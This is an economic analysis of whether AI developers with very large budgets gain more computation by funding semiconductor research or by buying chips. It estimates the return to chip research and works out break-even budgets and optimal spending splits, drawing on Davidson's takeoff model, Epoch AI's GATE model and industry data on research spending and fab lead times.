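Here w is the number of doublings of FLOP per dollar that come with each doubling of cumulative chip production. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, w is 0.32. If cumulative production also grows by 15% a year, learning accounts for about 5 of the 28 percentage points of growth in Davidson's GPU data, and r falls from 5.2 to 4.3. If each doubling instead cuts costs by 30% and cumulative production grows by 25% a year, r falls to 2.8. These inputs are only illustrative, but a plausible amount of learning could remove nearly half of the apparent return to research.

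The AI boom is a rough test of the learning effect because production rose abruptly. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and H200 rose about tenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024. Over the same period, the H100's estimated price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000, and average performance per dollar across all AI chips barely improved. The large gain came when Nvidia introduced a new design. This is evidence against a strong learning effect, at least on the prices buyers paid. Nvidia's costs may have fallen further, and the company may have kept the savings as profit.

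Learning by doing weakens the case for research. It means that research produced a smaller share of past progress, and that a developer who spends everything on chips also helps make later chips cheaper.

#### Science from outside the industry

Chip companies use optics, chemistry and materials science that they didn't pay for. Bloom and colleagues concluded that this couldn't explain the fall in productivity they found, because outside help would make chip research look more productive.

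The same effect is a problem for a buyer, though, because the buyer would benefit from advances elsewhere even without funding chip research. If outside science supplied 5 of the 28 points of yearly growth, chip research supplied only 23, and r is again about 4.3.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. This suggests that a sudden increase in chip research alone would achieve less than the historical figures imply, because chips made their past gains while the other fields were growing too. Also funding the relevant physics and materials research should bring returns closer to historical levels, but it would cost more.

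### Which research to count

The estimates also depend heavily on whose budgets go into the stock. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adding up research for Moore's law. Dividing the 35% growth of transistor counts by each measure's growth gives these values:

| Research included | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
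| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialist companies at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All research by semiconductor companies, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

A narrow measure can be very misleading, as the row for Intel shows. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of semiconductor research in 1971, so most of the 347-fold increase is a small company becoming a large one. Even without Intel, r ranges from 4.6 to 7.3. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues had put the rise in researchers at 75-fold, which would make r about 3.5. Their 2020 article kept the 18-fold figure. Research productivity is falling under all of these measures, but the rate of the fall, which determines r, varies a lot.

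The problem is worse for recent AI chips. If only Nvidia's research counts, Davidson's figures of about $4 billion in 2021 and 14% yearly growth before that imply a stock of about $29 billion. Nvidia's budgets have been much larger since then, which makes the stock grow about 24% a year from 2023 to 2025. For the same chips and the same progress, r is then 1.7 instead of 7.1.

An r of 1.7 means that each doubling costs 50% more than the one before. Nvidia's research may still be a good investment, because its research stock is far smaller than the industry's and a given sum enlarges it by a much higher percentage. If Nvidia's engineers deserved all the credit for the progress, a billion dollars spent on them would achieve about seven times as much as a billion spread across the industry.

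Nvidia's research clearly doesn't account for all of the progress, because its designs depend on TSMC's processes, ASML's machines and faster memory. But the industry's total research spending includes work on car chips and phone cameras, which does little for AI. The right figure for a buyer lies between an estimate based on Nvidia's spending alone and one based on the industry's total, and depends on which research the buyer would fund.

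*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that chip design now offers better returns than manufacturing research. It cites work by Davies and Sankaralingam in which moving from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process sped up transformers, the networks behind today's language models, by a factor of at most 2.9. Three generations of Moore's law would have given a factor of 8. Specialized designs on the 12-nanometre process beat general-purpose ones on a 7-nanometre process by a factor of 2.2 in training and 2.5 in serving users.

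These comparisons measure the gains but not the cost of the research. They also compare specialized chips with general-purpose ones, and AI chip buyers have already made much of that switch. Still, they fit Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains, in which finer processes contributed surprisingly little. Over the next few years, spending on chip design will probably pay off better than spending on finer processes. It would be risky to assume this for several more doublings, because the largest savings in design have already been made.

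### Gains that can't be repeated

Shorter number formats are the clearest example of a gain that will run out. Past estimates of r would be too high for the future if they included it. Davidson's 5.2 mostly avoids this problem because Epoch AI's 2022 study measured 32-bit speed. That measure also leaves out most of the benefit of Nvidia's circuits for matrix multiplication, which work mainly on shorter numbers.

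The effect shows up in Del Sozzo and colleagues' longer record of Nvidia's data center chips, which covers 2007 to 2025. With a rough correction for inflation and a research stock growing at 5.4%, r is about 5.4 for 32-bit numbers and 6.8 for 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's measure for 2023 to 2025 already adjusts for number format, except for the GB300's unusually high 4-bit speed. That exception accounts for the difference between an r of 7.1 and one of 6.0.

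Excluding every gain that can't be repeated would be too strict. All research produces one-off gains, since nobody can invent the same circuit twice, and using shorter numbers also took research, because engineers had to work out how to make them accurate enough. The important question is whether new ideas will replace the old ones at a similar cost. The power law assumes that they will, with each doubling costing only 14% more than the last. Even Davidson's adjustment for physical limits wouldn't account for easy ideas running out well before those limits.

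### The return on the next dollar

A buyer considering extra research needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. The historical data show only what the average dollar achieved.

The model assumes that extra research would have been as productive as the research companies were already doing. The research stock was about $1.5 trillion in 2022, so another $1 billion would have added about 0.07% to it. Multiplied by 5.2, that raises FLOP per dollar by about 0.35%. Dividing the 28% growth rate by the $80 billion spent that year gives the same 0.35% per billion.

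That is probably too optimistic. Companies try to fund their best projects first, so the remaining ones should be worse on average. New researchers may also duplicate existing work, which the crowding exponent accounts for. If research caused only half of the historical gain, r would be 2.6 and a billion dollars would have bought less than 0.2%, even without accounting for weaker projects.

There are two reasons not to discount the figure too much. First, a chip company chooses projects by what it can earn from them, not by what they are worth to buyers, so it may turn down some that would save AI developers a great deal. Second, measured research spending partly reflects talent because, as Bloom and colleagues point out, less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. They also expect duplication to be a bigger problem when research doubles within a year than when it grows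 gradually.

An r of about 5 fairly summarizes the historical record for the industry as a whole, while a value closer to 3 is more cautious for a buyer who has to pay for the improvement. The lower figure is a judgment that none of these datasets can establish. But even at an r of 3, each doubling costs only 26% more than the one before, which is still much better than in most fields economists have studied.

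### Why researchers alone achieve less

Davidson and colleagues kept his estimate in a later paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought. They use about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. Because they were studying what would happen if AI systems did the thinking in chip research, they also needed a figure for cognitive work alone, which they expect to be lower but probably still above 1.

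It is lower because chip research also needs test chips, laboratories, prototype machines and computation. If the number of engineers doubles but the laboratories stay the same size, the engineers have to wait for equipment, and total research input less than doubles. A common way to represent this is:

research input = labourᵃ × equipment^(1 − a)

The exponent a is the share of research that depends on labour. If a is 0.6, doubling the labour alone multiplies research input by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Each doubling of labour then brings 0.6 × 5.2, or about 3.1, doublings of FLOP per dollar. This return would drop below 1 only if labour's share were less than about a fifth. The formula is fairly generous, because it assumes that engineers can always partly make up for missing equipment. If a new process needs a certain number of test wafers, more engineers won't help once those run out.

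Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that AI software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cognitive work, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Chip research appears to have a higher return, even after the adjustment for labour. That doesn't necessarily make it the better purchase, because the return is measured per doubling of effort, and the chip industry's effort is much larger and so would cost more to double.

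A developer can buy equipment as well as hire engineers, so the return to all inputs is more relevant to its decision. But it has to budget for both, because a team of chip designers without access to test production would be a poor substitute for the research that produced the historical gains.

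## When research beats buying more chips, and how much to spend

A developer that pays for research has less money left for chips, so the better chips have to make up for the missing ones. Suppose the developer has a budget B for chips and research together, and research costing R would multiply FLOP per dollar by a factor k. Buying only chips gives it B dollars' worth of computation at today's rate. Paying for the research first gives it (B − R) × k. Research pays if the second amount is larger, which means:

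R < B × (1 − 1/k)

The limit on research spending is half the budget for a doubling, a third for a 50% improvement, and a little over 9% for a 10% improvement.

Davidson's footnote therefore describes a break-even deal if the $500 billion comes out of the trillion, but a better one if it comes on top. In the second case, the buyer spends $1.5 trillion and gets computation that would cost $2 trillion today, a third more than $1.5 trillion of chips alone would provide. The buyer could pay up to $1 trillion for the doubling before buying only chips became better.

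A buyer that needs a fixed amount of computation faces the same limit on research spending as one with a fixed budget, because doubling the computation it gets per dollar would halve its bill.

### The two-for-two rule

Chip designers already use a version of this rule for much smaller projects. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studies data centers full of chips designed for a single task, such as converting video. It restates the group's 2016 "two-for-two" rule, under which a custom chip at least breaks even if the computation currently costs more than twice as much as developing the chip and the new chip more than halves the cost of each operation.

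These conditions are the break-even rule with k = 2. In an example from *Moonwalk*, YouTube spends $30 million a year on converting video and could develop a custom chip for $10 million. If the chip halves the cost of the work, YouTube pays $25 million in the first year, including development, and $15 million in each later year. Because the yearly bill is three times the development cost, even cutting the cost of the work by a factor of 1.5 would break even within a year.

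A project can fail the two-for-two test and still pay off. If the computation costs only 1.5 times as much as developing the chip, a threefold improvement is enough to break even. Khazraee and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 10,000-fold for video conversion, compared with an Intel server. With gains that large, the development cost is the only real obstacle. AI developers can't expect similar gains, because they already buy chips designed for AI.

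*Moonwalk* also shows why the best amount to spend depends on the size of the workload. A chipmaker needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print a design onto silicon. In Khazraee and colleagues' data, a set cost $2.25 million for a 28-nanometre process and $5.7 million for a 16-nanometre one. Each dollar of silicon bought about 1.5 times as much speed on the newer process. Under the break-even rule, if we count only masks and silicon, the extra $3.45 million pays for itself when the buyer would otherwise spend more than about $10 million on 28-nanometre silicon. The researchers concluded that an older process would be cheaper overall for many workloads.

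The sums are far larger for AI, but custom chips can still pass the test easily. If a new chip design cost $2 billion and gave 1.5 times the FLOP per dollar, it would save money overall for any developer that planned to spend more than $6 billion on chips the design could replace. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about eight times that amount. Improving the whole industry's technology is much more expensive, and the buyer has to decide how much improvement to pay for.

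### The best split when more research brings more progress

Davidson's model gives the gain from any amount of research. FLOP per dollar varies as Sʳ, so raising the research stock from S to S + R multiplies FLOP per dollar by ((S + R) ÷ S)ʳ. The buyer's total computation, measured in dollars' worth at today's rate, is:

computation = (B − R) × ((S + R) ÷ S)ʳ

A small extra amount of research has two effects. Each dollar taken from chips reduces computation by a fraction 1 ÷ (B − R), and each dollar added to the stock raises it by a fraction r ÷ (S + R). The buyer should keep moving money into research until the two fractions are equal:

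r ÷ (S + R) = 1 ÷ (B − R)

Solving for R gives the best amount to spend:

R = (rB − S) ÷ (1 + r)

This is a maximum because the benefit of another dollar of research falls as the stock grows, while the cost rises as the chip budget shrinks. If the formula gives a negative number, the buyer should spend nothing on research. Research therefore pays only if:

B > S ÷ r

At the best split, the research stock is r times as large as the amount spent on chips. The stock includes all the research that others have already paid for, so a small buyer already exceeds that ratio and should spend only on chips. Once its budget passes the threshold, it should put r ÷ (1 + r) of every additional dollar into research, which is 84 cents when r is 5.2.

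### How large is the research stock?

The stock's size follows from its growth rate, without adding up decades of budgets:

S = yearly research ÷ growth rate of the stock

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts yearly research spending at $70 to $80 billion and the research stock's growth at 5.4% a year. Dividing $75 billion by 0.054 gives a stock of about $1.4 trillion. The spending figure fits the research firm IC Insights' count of $71.4 billion for 2021 and its forecast of $80.5 billion for 2022, both reported in Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* (2022). The growth rate is less certain. At 4.5% the stock would be about $1.7 trillion, and at 6.5% about $1.2 trillion.

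The chip industry's research spending seems to have passed $108.6 billion in 2024, two years earlier than IC Insights expected. According to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024), Intel's $16 billion was 16% of the industry's research spending in 2023, which implies a total of $100 billion. TechSpot reports that the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. If the rest of the industry grew at the same rate, the total for 2024 was about $117 billion.

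The rough estimate of $120 billion for 2026 is probably too low. Nvidia's yearly research budget alone is about $15 billion higher than in 2024. If the other companies increased theirs by 7% a year, the industry now spends close to $150 billion a year on research.

To bring the stock up to date, start with about $1.5 trillion in 2022. Inflation since then raises that to roughly $1.7 trillion in today's money, and four years of new research add about $0.5 trillion. The stock is now about $2.2 trillion. (It has also grown faster than the lower spending estimate implied, which reduces r for 2023 to 2025 from 7.1 to about 6.)

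### A threshold that doesn't depend on the stock

The threshold budget, S ÷ r, turns out not to need an estimate of the stock at all. S is yearly research divided by the stock's growth rate, and r is the growth rate of FLOP per dollar divided by that same growth rate. When S is divided by r, the stock's growth rate cancels out:

threshold budget = yearly research ÷ growth rate of FLOP per dollar

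With Davidson's figures, the break-even budget is $75 billion ÷ 0.28, or about $270 billion. If $75 billion of research raises FLOP per dollar by 28%, a buyer with $270 billion gains about $75 billion worth of computation from it. Only a larger buyer gains more than the research costs.

With $150 billion of research in 2026 and continuous growth of 40% a year, the threshold is about $375 billion. It is about $480 billion at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for recent growth and about $290 billion at the high end. AI chip purchases are within that range, at roughly $400 billion a year, so buyers taken together already spend about enough for extra research to break even on a single year's purchases.

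This assumes that research caused all of the growth. If it caused only half, the threshold doubles to $750 billion. But the threshold falls if a buyer can choose to fund only the most useful research. AI chip design costs about $35 billion a year, and if it had caused all the progress, the threshold would be under $90 billion. OpenAI's computing budget would pass that in 2027 if it kept growing at its recent rate. This estimate gives chip design too much credit, because progress also relies on better manufacturing and memory, but it suggests that targeted research could be worthwhile long before a buyer was large enough to justify funding the whole industry's research.

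### The trillion-dollar budget

With Davidson's original figures, a stock of $1.4 trillion and an r of 5.2, doubling FLOP per dollar requires raising the stock by 14.3%, which costs about $200 billion. A buyer with $1 trillion could pay for the doubling, spend the remaining $800 billion on chips and get 1.6 times as much computation as from spending the full $1 trillion on chips.

It could do even better by continuing. The formula for the best split gives:

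R = (5.2 × 1,000 − 1,400) ÷ 6.2 ≈ $610 billion

The stock then grows by 44% and FLOP per dollar rises 6.6-fold. With the remaining $390 billion, the buyer gets about 2.6 times the computation that $1 trillion of chips would provide today. These results change greatly with r:

| r | Cost of a doubling | Threshold budget | Best research spending out of $1 trillion | Computation (chips only = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
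| 1 | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion | None | 1.00 |
| 2 | $580 billion | $700 billion | $200 billion | 1.04 |
| 3 | $360 billion | $470 billion | $400 billion | 1.28 |
| 5.2 | $200 billion | $270 billion | $610 billion | 2.56 |
| 7.1 | $140 billion | $200 billion | $700 billion | 5.34 |

The footnote's doubling is worthwhile only if r is above about 2.3, where it costs less than half the budget. At an r of 2, the full doubling would leave the buyer with less computation, but a smaller research programme would still add about 4%. At an r of 1, no amount of research would be worth its cost to a buyer with $1 trillion.

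A buyer has to choose its spending without knowing r, and overspending can be expensive. The next table shows how much computation a $1 trillion budget would provide for three levels of research spending, again compared with buying only chips:

| Research spending | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| $400 billion | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 2.22 |
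| $610 billion | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 2.56 |

A buyer that trusts Davidson's estimate and spends $610 billion on research loses a fifth of its computation if r is 2. Spending $400 billion gives up some of the gain if r is 5.2, but loses only about 1% if r is 2. Since the historical estimates of r may be too high for a buyer that adds its own research, $400 billion looks more sensible, and $200 billion is safer still.

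### Today's budgets

The stock is larger now than when Davidson wrote, so another doubling costs more. With a stock of $2.2 trillion, a doubling costs about $310 billion if r is 5.2 and $570 billion if r is 3. If r is 3, a buyer with $1 trillion would end up with less computation by paying for the doubling in the footnote.

But the budgets have grown much faster than the stock. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest US technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the latest 2026 plans of four companies at $720 to $740 billion in total: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion at Meta. Gartner forecasts more than $1.3 trillion for all AI infrastructure.

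The table applies the formula to these budgets as if a single buyer controlled each of them and spent it only once:

| Budget | Best research spending, r = 5.2 | Computation (chips only = 1) | Best research spending, r = 3 | Computation (chips only = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI's computation in 2026) | None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| $400 billion (AI chip purchases in 2026) | None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
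| $730 billion (capital spending of four companies) | $260 billion | 1.15 | None | 1.00 |
| $1 trillion | $480 billion | 1.45 | $200 billion | 1.04 |
| $1.3 trillion (all AI infrastructure) | $740 billion | 1.95 | $425 billion | 1.14 |
| $2 trillion | $1,320 billion | 3.92 | $950 billion | 1.54 |

The rows for capital spending and AI infrastructure somewhat overstate the relevant budgets, because part of that money goes to land, buildings and other things that chip research doesn't improve. OpenAI's budget is far below the threshold for either value of r. Even the four largest spenders together would gain only 15% at an r of 5.2 and nothing at an r of 3.

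Passing the threshold makes little difference at first. With r at 5.2, the threshold is about $420 billion, and a buyer with $500 billion would gain only about 1% from research. The gains then grow quickly, because a larger budget pays for more research and buys more of the improved chips. Doubling the budget from $1 trillion to $2 trillion multiplies total computation by more than five. A single $2 trillion budget would also yield almost four times as much computation as twenty separate budgets of $100 billion, because none of the smaller buyers would do any research.

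### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the buyer pays for the research, waits for the results and then buys all its chips at once. But research takes years, and a buyer that waits gives up the use of chips it could have bought sooner. The rest of the industry also keeps doing research in the meantime, so part of the improvement would have happened without the buyer's money.

The formula also treats $610 billion as equally productive whether the buyer spends it in one year or in ten. The whole industry spent $75 billion a year on research, so $610 billion is about eight years of its spending. Crowding would make a sudden increase that large much less productive, so the largest figures in the tables are the least reliable. They are best read as evidence that a very large buyer could spend more than a modest sum on worthwhile research, not as practical spending plans.

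It also does not consider rivals. Research that leads to a better chip everyone can buy may satisfy a developer that wants more computation, but it would be much less useful to one that wants a lead over its competitors.

The case for research is stronger for AI chip buyers as a group than it seems from the one-year table, because they buy chips every year and an improvement made now carries over into later generations. If research came before three years of purchases at $400 billion a year, the relevant budget would be $1.2 trillion. With today's stock and r at 5.2, the best split between research and chips would then give 1.76 times as much computation as buying chips alone, or 1.10 times as much with r at 3.

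This benefit fades because other companies keep adding to the stock. An extra $100 billion enlarges a $2.2 trillion stock by 4.5%, but one twice that size by only 2.3%. If the stock keeps growing at about 7% a year, the advantage from a given sum halves in roughly ten years. Future chip purchases are also uncertain. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. A company that had to cut its chip purchases would get much less from research it had already paid for.

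### How GATE chooses between chips and research

In Davidson's model, research spending grows at a set rate until it reaches 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year. That is a quarter of the $10 trillion a year the model allows for computation. The model doesn't calculate the best split between the two.

Epoch AI's *GATE* does look for the best split. It imagines a planner who controls the whole world economy and divides each year's output among five uses:

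output ≥ consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital

The planner wants to make people as well off as possible over time. Future well-being counts for 5% less with each year of delay, and an extra dollar of consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer. More computation lets AI do more of the economy's work, which raises later output. There is no simple formula for the best plan, so a program starts with a trial plan and repeatedly adjusts each year's spending until it finds no further improvement.

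Hardware efficiency, H, is the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year. It grows with yearly research spending, I:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

Lambda is the crowding exponent, phi measures how much harder progress gets as chips improve, and theta sets the overall pace. The model then multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of doublings that remain before H reaches its physical maximum. With the default maximum, the first doubling reduces this fraction from 1 to 0.94.

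Chips also wear out. The stock of working computation, Q, changes each year by:

change in Q = chips bought × H − δ × Q

Here the chips bought are measured at their ordinary price, and δ is the share of computing capacity lost each year. The default values that matter most for the choice between chips and research are:

| Quantity | Default value |
|---|---|
| Spending on chips at the start | $200 billion a year |
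| Hardware research at the start | $100 billion a year |
| Growth of H at the start | 27.5% a year |
| Crowding exponent, λ | 0.14 |
| Growing difficulty, φ | 0.0769 |
| Pace of progress, θ | 0.192 |
| Capacity lost each year, δ | 30% |

The $100 billion for research is a rough estimate. Epoch AI started with Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that the second-largest company spent half as much, the third-largest a third as much, and so on for about 100 companies, which gives a total of about 5.2 times Intel's budget. TechInsights later put Intel's share of the total at 16%, which implies a little over six times Intel's budget, so the assumption was reasonable.

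#### A much lower return on money

When H is far from the physical maximum, *GATE* settles into steady progress in which each doubling of yearly research brings λ ÷ φ doublings of H. With the default values, this ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.0769, or about 1.8, although Epoch AI cites Davidson's figure of 5.2 as its source.

The difference comes from adjusting only one of the two numbers. Epoch AI started with a λ of 0.4, taken from research on the chess program Stockfish, and divided it by 5.2 to get φ. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, because doubling research spending less than doubles the amount of research, but left φ unchanged. Davidson's 5.2 already relates progress to dollars of research, so this adjustment probably isn't justified. Dividing the reduced λ by 5.2 instead would give a φ of 0.027 and keep the long-run return at 5.2.

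The low λ matters even more for a sudden increase in spending. If the planner doubles hardware research from $100 billion to $200 billion in the first year, growth rises by a factor of 2^0.14, or about 1.10, from 27.5% to 30.3%. The second $100 billion therefore adds less than 3 percentage points of growth, compared with 27.5 from the first. Adding $610 billion in one year would raise growth only to about 36%, while Davidson's formula without crowding gives a 6.6-fold improvement for the same money.

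At *GATE*'s starting point, an extra $1 billion of research raises H by about 0.04%. That gain is worth $1 billion only if it applies to about $2.6 trillion of chip purchases, or thirteen years of purchases at the starting rate. If crowding is ignored, less than two years of purchases would be enough. The planner can still have good reason to increase research early, because the research benefits all later purchases, which become very large if AI makes the economy grow quickly.

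#### The cost of expanding quickly

In the simple formula, a trillion dollars buys ten times as many chips as $100 billion. *GATE* makes fast expansion more expensive, since factories and their suppliers can't grow overnight:

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((a × N × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1)

N is the value of the new chips at their ordinary price. By default, χ is 4 and a is two years. If the planner expands computing capacity by half in one year, it pays 3.75 times the new chips' ordinary price overall. The last dollar's worth of chips, measured at the ordinary price, costs $8.

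The extra cost doesn't favor research in *GATE*, because it depends on how much computing capacity the planner adds, regardless of how many chips provide it. Starting from an expansion of one half, doubling the chip budget gives only 36% more new capacity, and doubling H gives the same increase. In reality, a faster chip that takes up no more factory time would ease the shortage, so *GATE* probably undervalues hardware research when chip factories are the bottleneck.

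#### The competing claim of software

The planner can also pay for research on software. In Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's model, software multiplies computation just as FLOP per dollar does. But in *GATE*, better software immediately improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips the planner buys afterwards.

*GATE*'s default values also make software research far cheaper than hardware research. Spending on software research starts at $5 billion a year and improves efficiency by 70% a year, with the same crowding exponent of 0.14. An extra $1 billion therefore raises software efficiency by about 2%, some fifty times the effect of the same sum on hardware. The real gap is probably smaller, because Epoch AI based the $5 billion on researchers' pay and left out the computation that software experiments use. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on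 research computation in 2024. In the model, the difficulty of improving software also rises faster than it does for hardware, with a φ of 0.32, and software has a lower default ceiling. Even so, a developer would need a good reason to spend its first research dollars on chips.

*GATE*'s planner acts for the whole world, so it gets every benefit of the research it pays for. Epoch AI includes an optional setting that lowers the planner's expected returns, to represent companies that keep only part of the gain.

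## How fast money can be turned into better chips

The formula for the best split between research and chips leaves out time. Before the buyer gets better chips, someone has to do the research, and a manufacturer has to learn to make the new chip and then produce enough of them. Money shortens some of these delays much more than others.

### Designs and factories

The quickest improvements come from new designs for a manufacturing process that factories already run. Once a design is finished, a factory can start printing it within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues. Designing the chip takes much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers need two to three years to learn how to design a complex chip on a new process, then another one or two years to test it and reach high-volume production, Tom's Hardware reports. A buyer who commissioned such a chip at the end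 of 2026 would get it in volume between late 2029 and late 2031.

TSMC has an interest in Wei's argument that money alone can't help a rival catch up, but its own planning fits those figures. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead because its processes have become more complex.

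Factories take about as long to build. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates of two to five years. SemiWiki quotes Wei in 2026 as saying construction takes two to three years and reaching full output another one to two, with "no shortcuts". TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026, but still didn't expect high-volume production there until the second half of 2027, even after moving the date earlier. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* also lists a new factory in Tainan for the first half of 2027 and one in Japan for 2028, and forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

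Chipmakers can sometimes make more AI chips without building new factories, by shifting capacity from other products. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. In 2025, AI chips brought in less than a fifth of its revenue and smartphone chips brought in 29%, so it could shift more capacity to AI chips if AI buyers outbid phone makers.

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, would be the tighter limits on making AI processors. It expected them to let the number of processors grow 30 to 100% a year. Spending on AI chips has since grown about 68% a year, although some of that growth reflects higher prices per chip.

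AI chip supply can grow a lot within a few years. Davidson wrote in 2023 that nobody could spend $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia's data center business was selling only about $10 billion a year. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the business sold $107.6 billion.

A better chip design still takes time to have an effect, because factories have to make the chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. A single developer could get enough new chips for its largest training run sooner by taking a bigger share of the output.

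TSMC spends several times as much on factories and equipment as on research, and it says that capacity for its 2-nanometre process costs substantially more than the same capacity at 3 nanometres. A buyer that paid for the research behind a new process would still get no chips until somebody paid for the factories.

### The long development of EUV

Some research takes decades. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) prints chip patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used, which allows finer details. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, gives ASML's account of its development:

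| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita presents early EUV images in Japan to a sceptical audience |
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first prototypes to two research centres |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2019 | The first commercial products with EUV-made chips go on sale |

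Volume production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography began 33 years after Kinoshita's talk and 22 years after ASML started its programme. Jos Benschop, who led the programme, had once predicted volume production in 2006.

It's uncertain how much time more money would have saved in developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. American researchers struggled to find support for it in the late 1980s, so earlier funding might have brought the first prototypes forward. Later, the obstacles were mostly technical. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, and it took years to make that light bright enough for a factory to print 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers then needed one or two generations of their own manufacturing processes to learn to use the machines. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for the research in 2012, but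 the first products didn't arrive until 2019.

EUV isn't typical of chip research, and most of the gains from one Nvidia chip to the next came from quicker kinds of work. But EUV shows that a buyer can't assume a fundamental advance will be usable within a few years of paying for it.

### Crowding

Crowding, which keeps a doubling of research spending from doubling the year's progress, has three main causes:

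- **Scarce engineers.** New people need training, often from the same experts who are doing the research. Companies can hire from each other, but that mostly raises salaries. TSMC's workforce grew only about 8% a year from 2009 to 2020.
- **Tasks that have to happen in order.** Chipmakers couldn't learn to use EUV in production until ASML had a working machine, and ASML couldn't finish the machine without a bright enough light source.
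- **Duplicated work.** The United States, Europe and Japan all had EUV programmes in the late 1990s. Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but two teams that solve the same problem don't produce twice the progress.

The crowding exponent, lambda (λ), combines these effects into one number:

effective research in a year = spending^λ

If λ is 1, there is no crowding. If λ is 0.5, doubling a year's spending raises effective research by 41%, and doubling effective research takes four times the spending. If λ is 2/3, doubling the spending raises effective research by 59%.

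Davidson's best guess for λ is about 2/3. One way to judge that figure is to compare a thousand researchers working for one year with one researcher working for a thousand years. The total hours are the same, but the lone researcher never duplicates anyone's work and can build on every earlier result. With λ at 2/3, the lone researcher achieves 1,000^(1/3), or ten, times as much, which seems plausible, though that is a judgment rather than a measurement.

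Historical trends can't settle the matter. When research spending grows steadily, the model gives:

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × λ × growth of yearly spending

The data determine only r multiplied by λ. An r of 5.2 with no crowding (λ = 1) fits them as well as an r of 10.4 with λ at 0.5. To separate the two, researchers would need data from a period when spending suddenly sped up or slowed down while little else changed. The much lower λ of 0.14 in *GATE* is even weaker evidence about chips, because that estimate started from research on a chess program.

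Part of the disagreement is about what λ should include. Davidson tried to leave out rising pay, so that a doubling of salaries wouldn't count as more research. A buyer with a fixed number of dollars has to count rising pay, so a λ somewhat below 2/3 is reasonable for judging the trillion-dollar argument.

### The cost of a doubling with crowding

If there is no crowding, one doubling of FLOP per dollar costs about $200 billion under Davidson's original figures, which include research spending of $75 billion a year. The cost is the same however quickly the buyer spends the money.

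Now suppose λ is 0.5. To fit the same history, r has to rise from 5.2 to 10.4. Effective research is the square root of spending, so with spending in billions of dollars, an ordinary year adds √75, or 8.66 units. If spending grows 5.4% a year, its square root grows 2.7% a year, and the effective stock is:

8.66 ÷ 0.027 ≈ 321 units

To double FLOP per dollar, this stock has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/10.4), or 6.9%, which is 22.1 units. If the buyer wants all of them in one year, on top of the industry's usual 8.66 units, the extra spending X has to satisfy:

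√(75 + X) = 8.66 + 22.1

X ≈ $870 billion

Over three years, the buyer needs only 7.4 extra units a year. That costs $182 billion a year, or about $550 billion in total. Over ten years, it needs 2.2 extra units a year, which costs $43 billion a year, or $430 billion altogether. The same steps with other values of λ give:

| λ | r that fits the same history | Doubling in one year | Over three years | Over ten years |
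|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no crowding) | 5.2 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 2/3 | 7.8 | $430 billion | $350 billion | $310 billion |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | $870 billion | $550 billion | $430 billion |
| 0.14 | 37 | More than world output | $17 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

Even if the buyer increases spending very gradually, some of the extra cost remains. With λ at 0.5, the next dollar of research still achieves only half as much as the average dollar, so the total never falls much below $380 billion.

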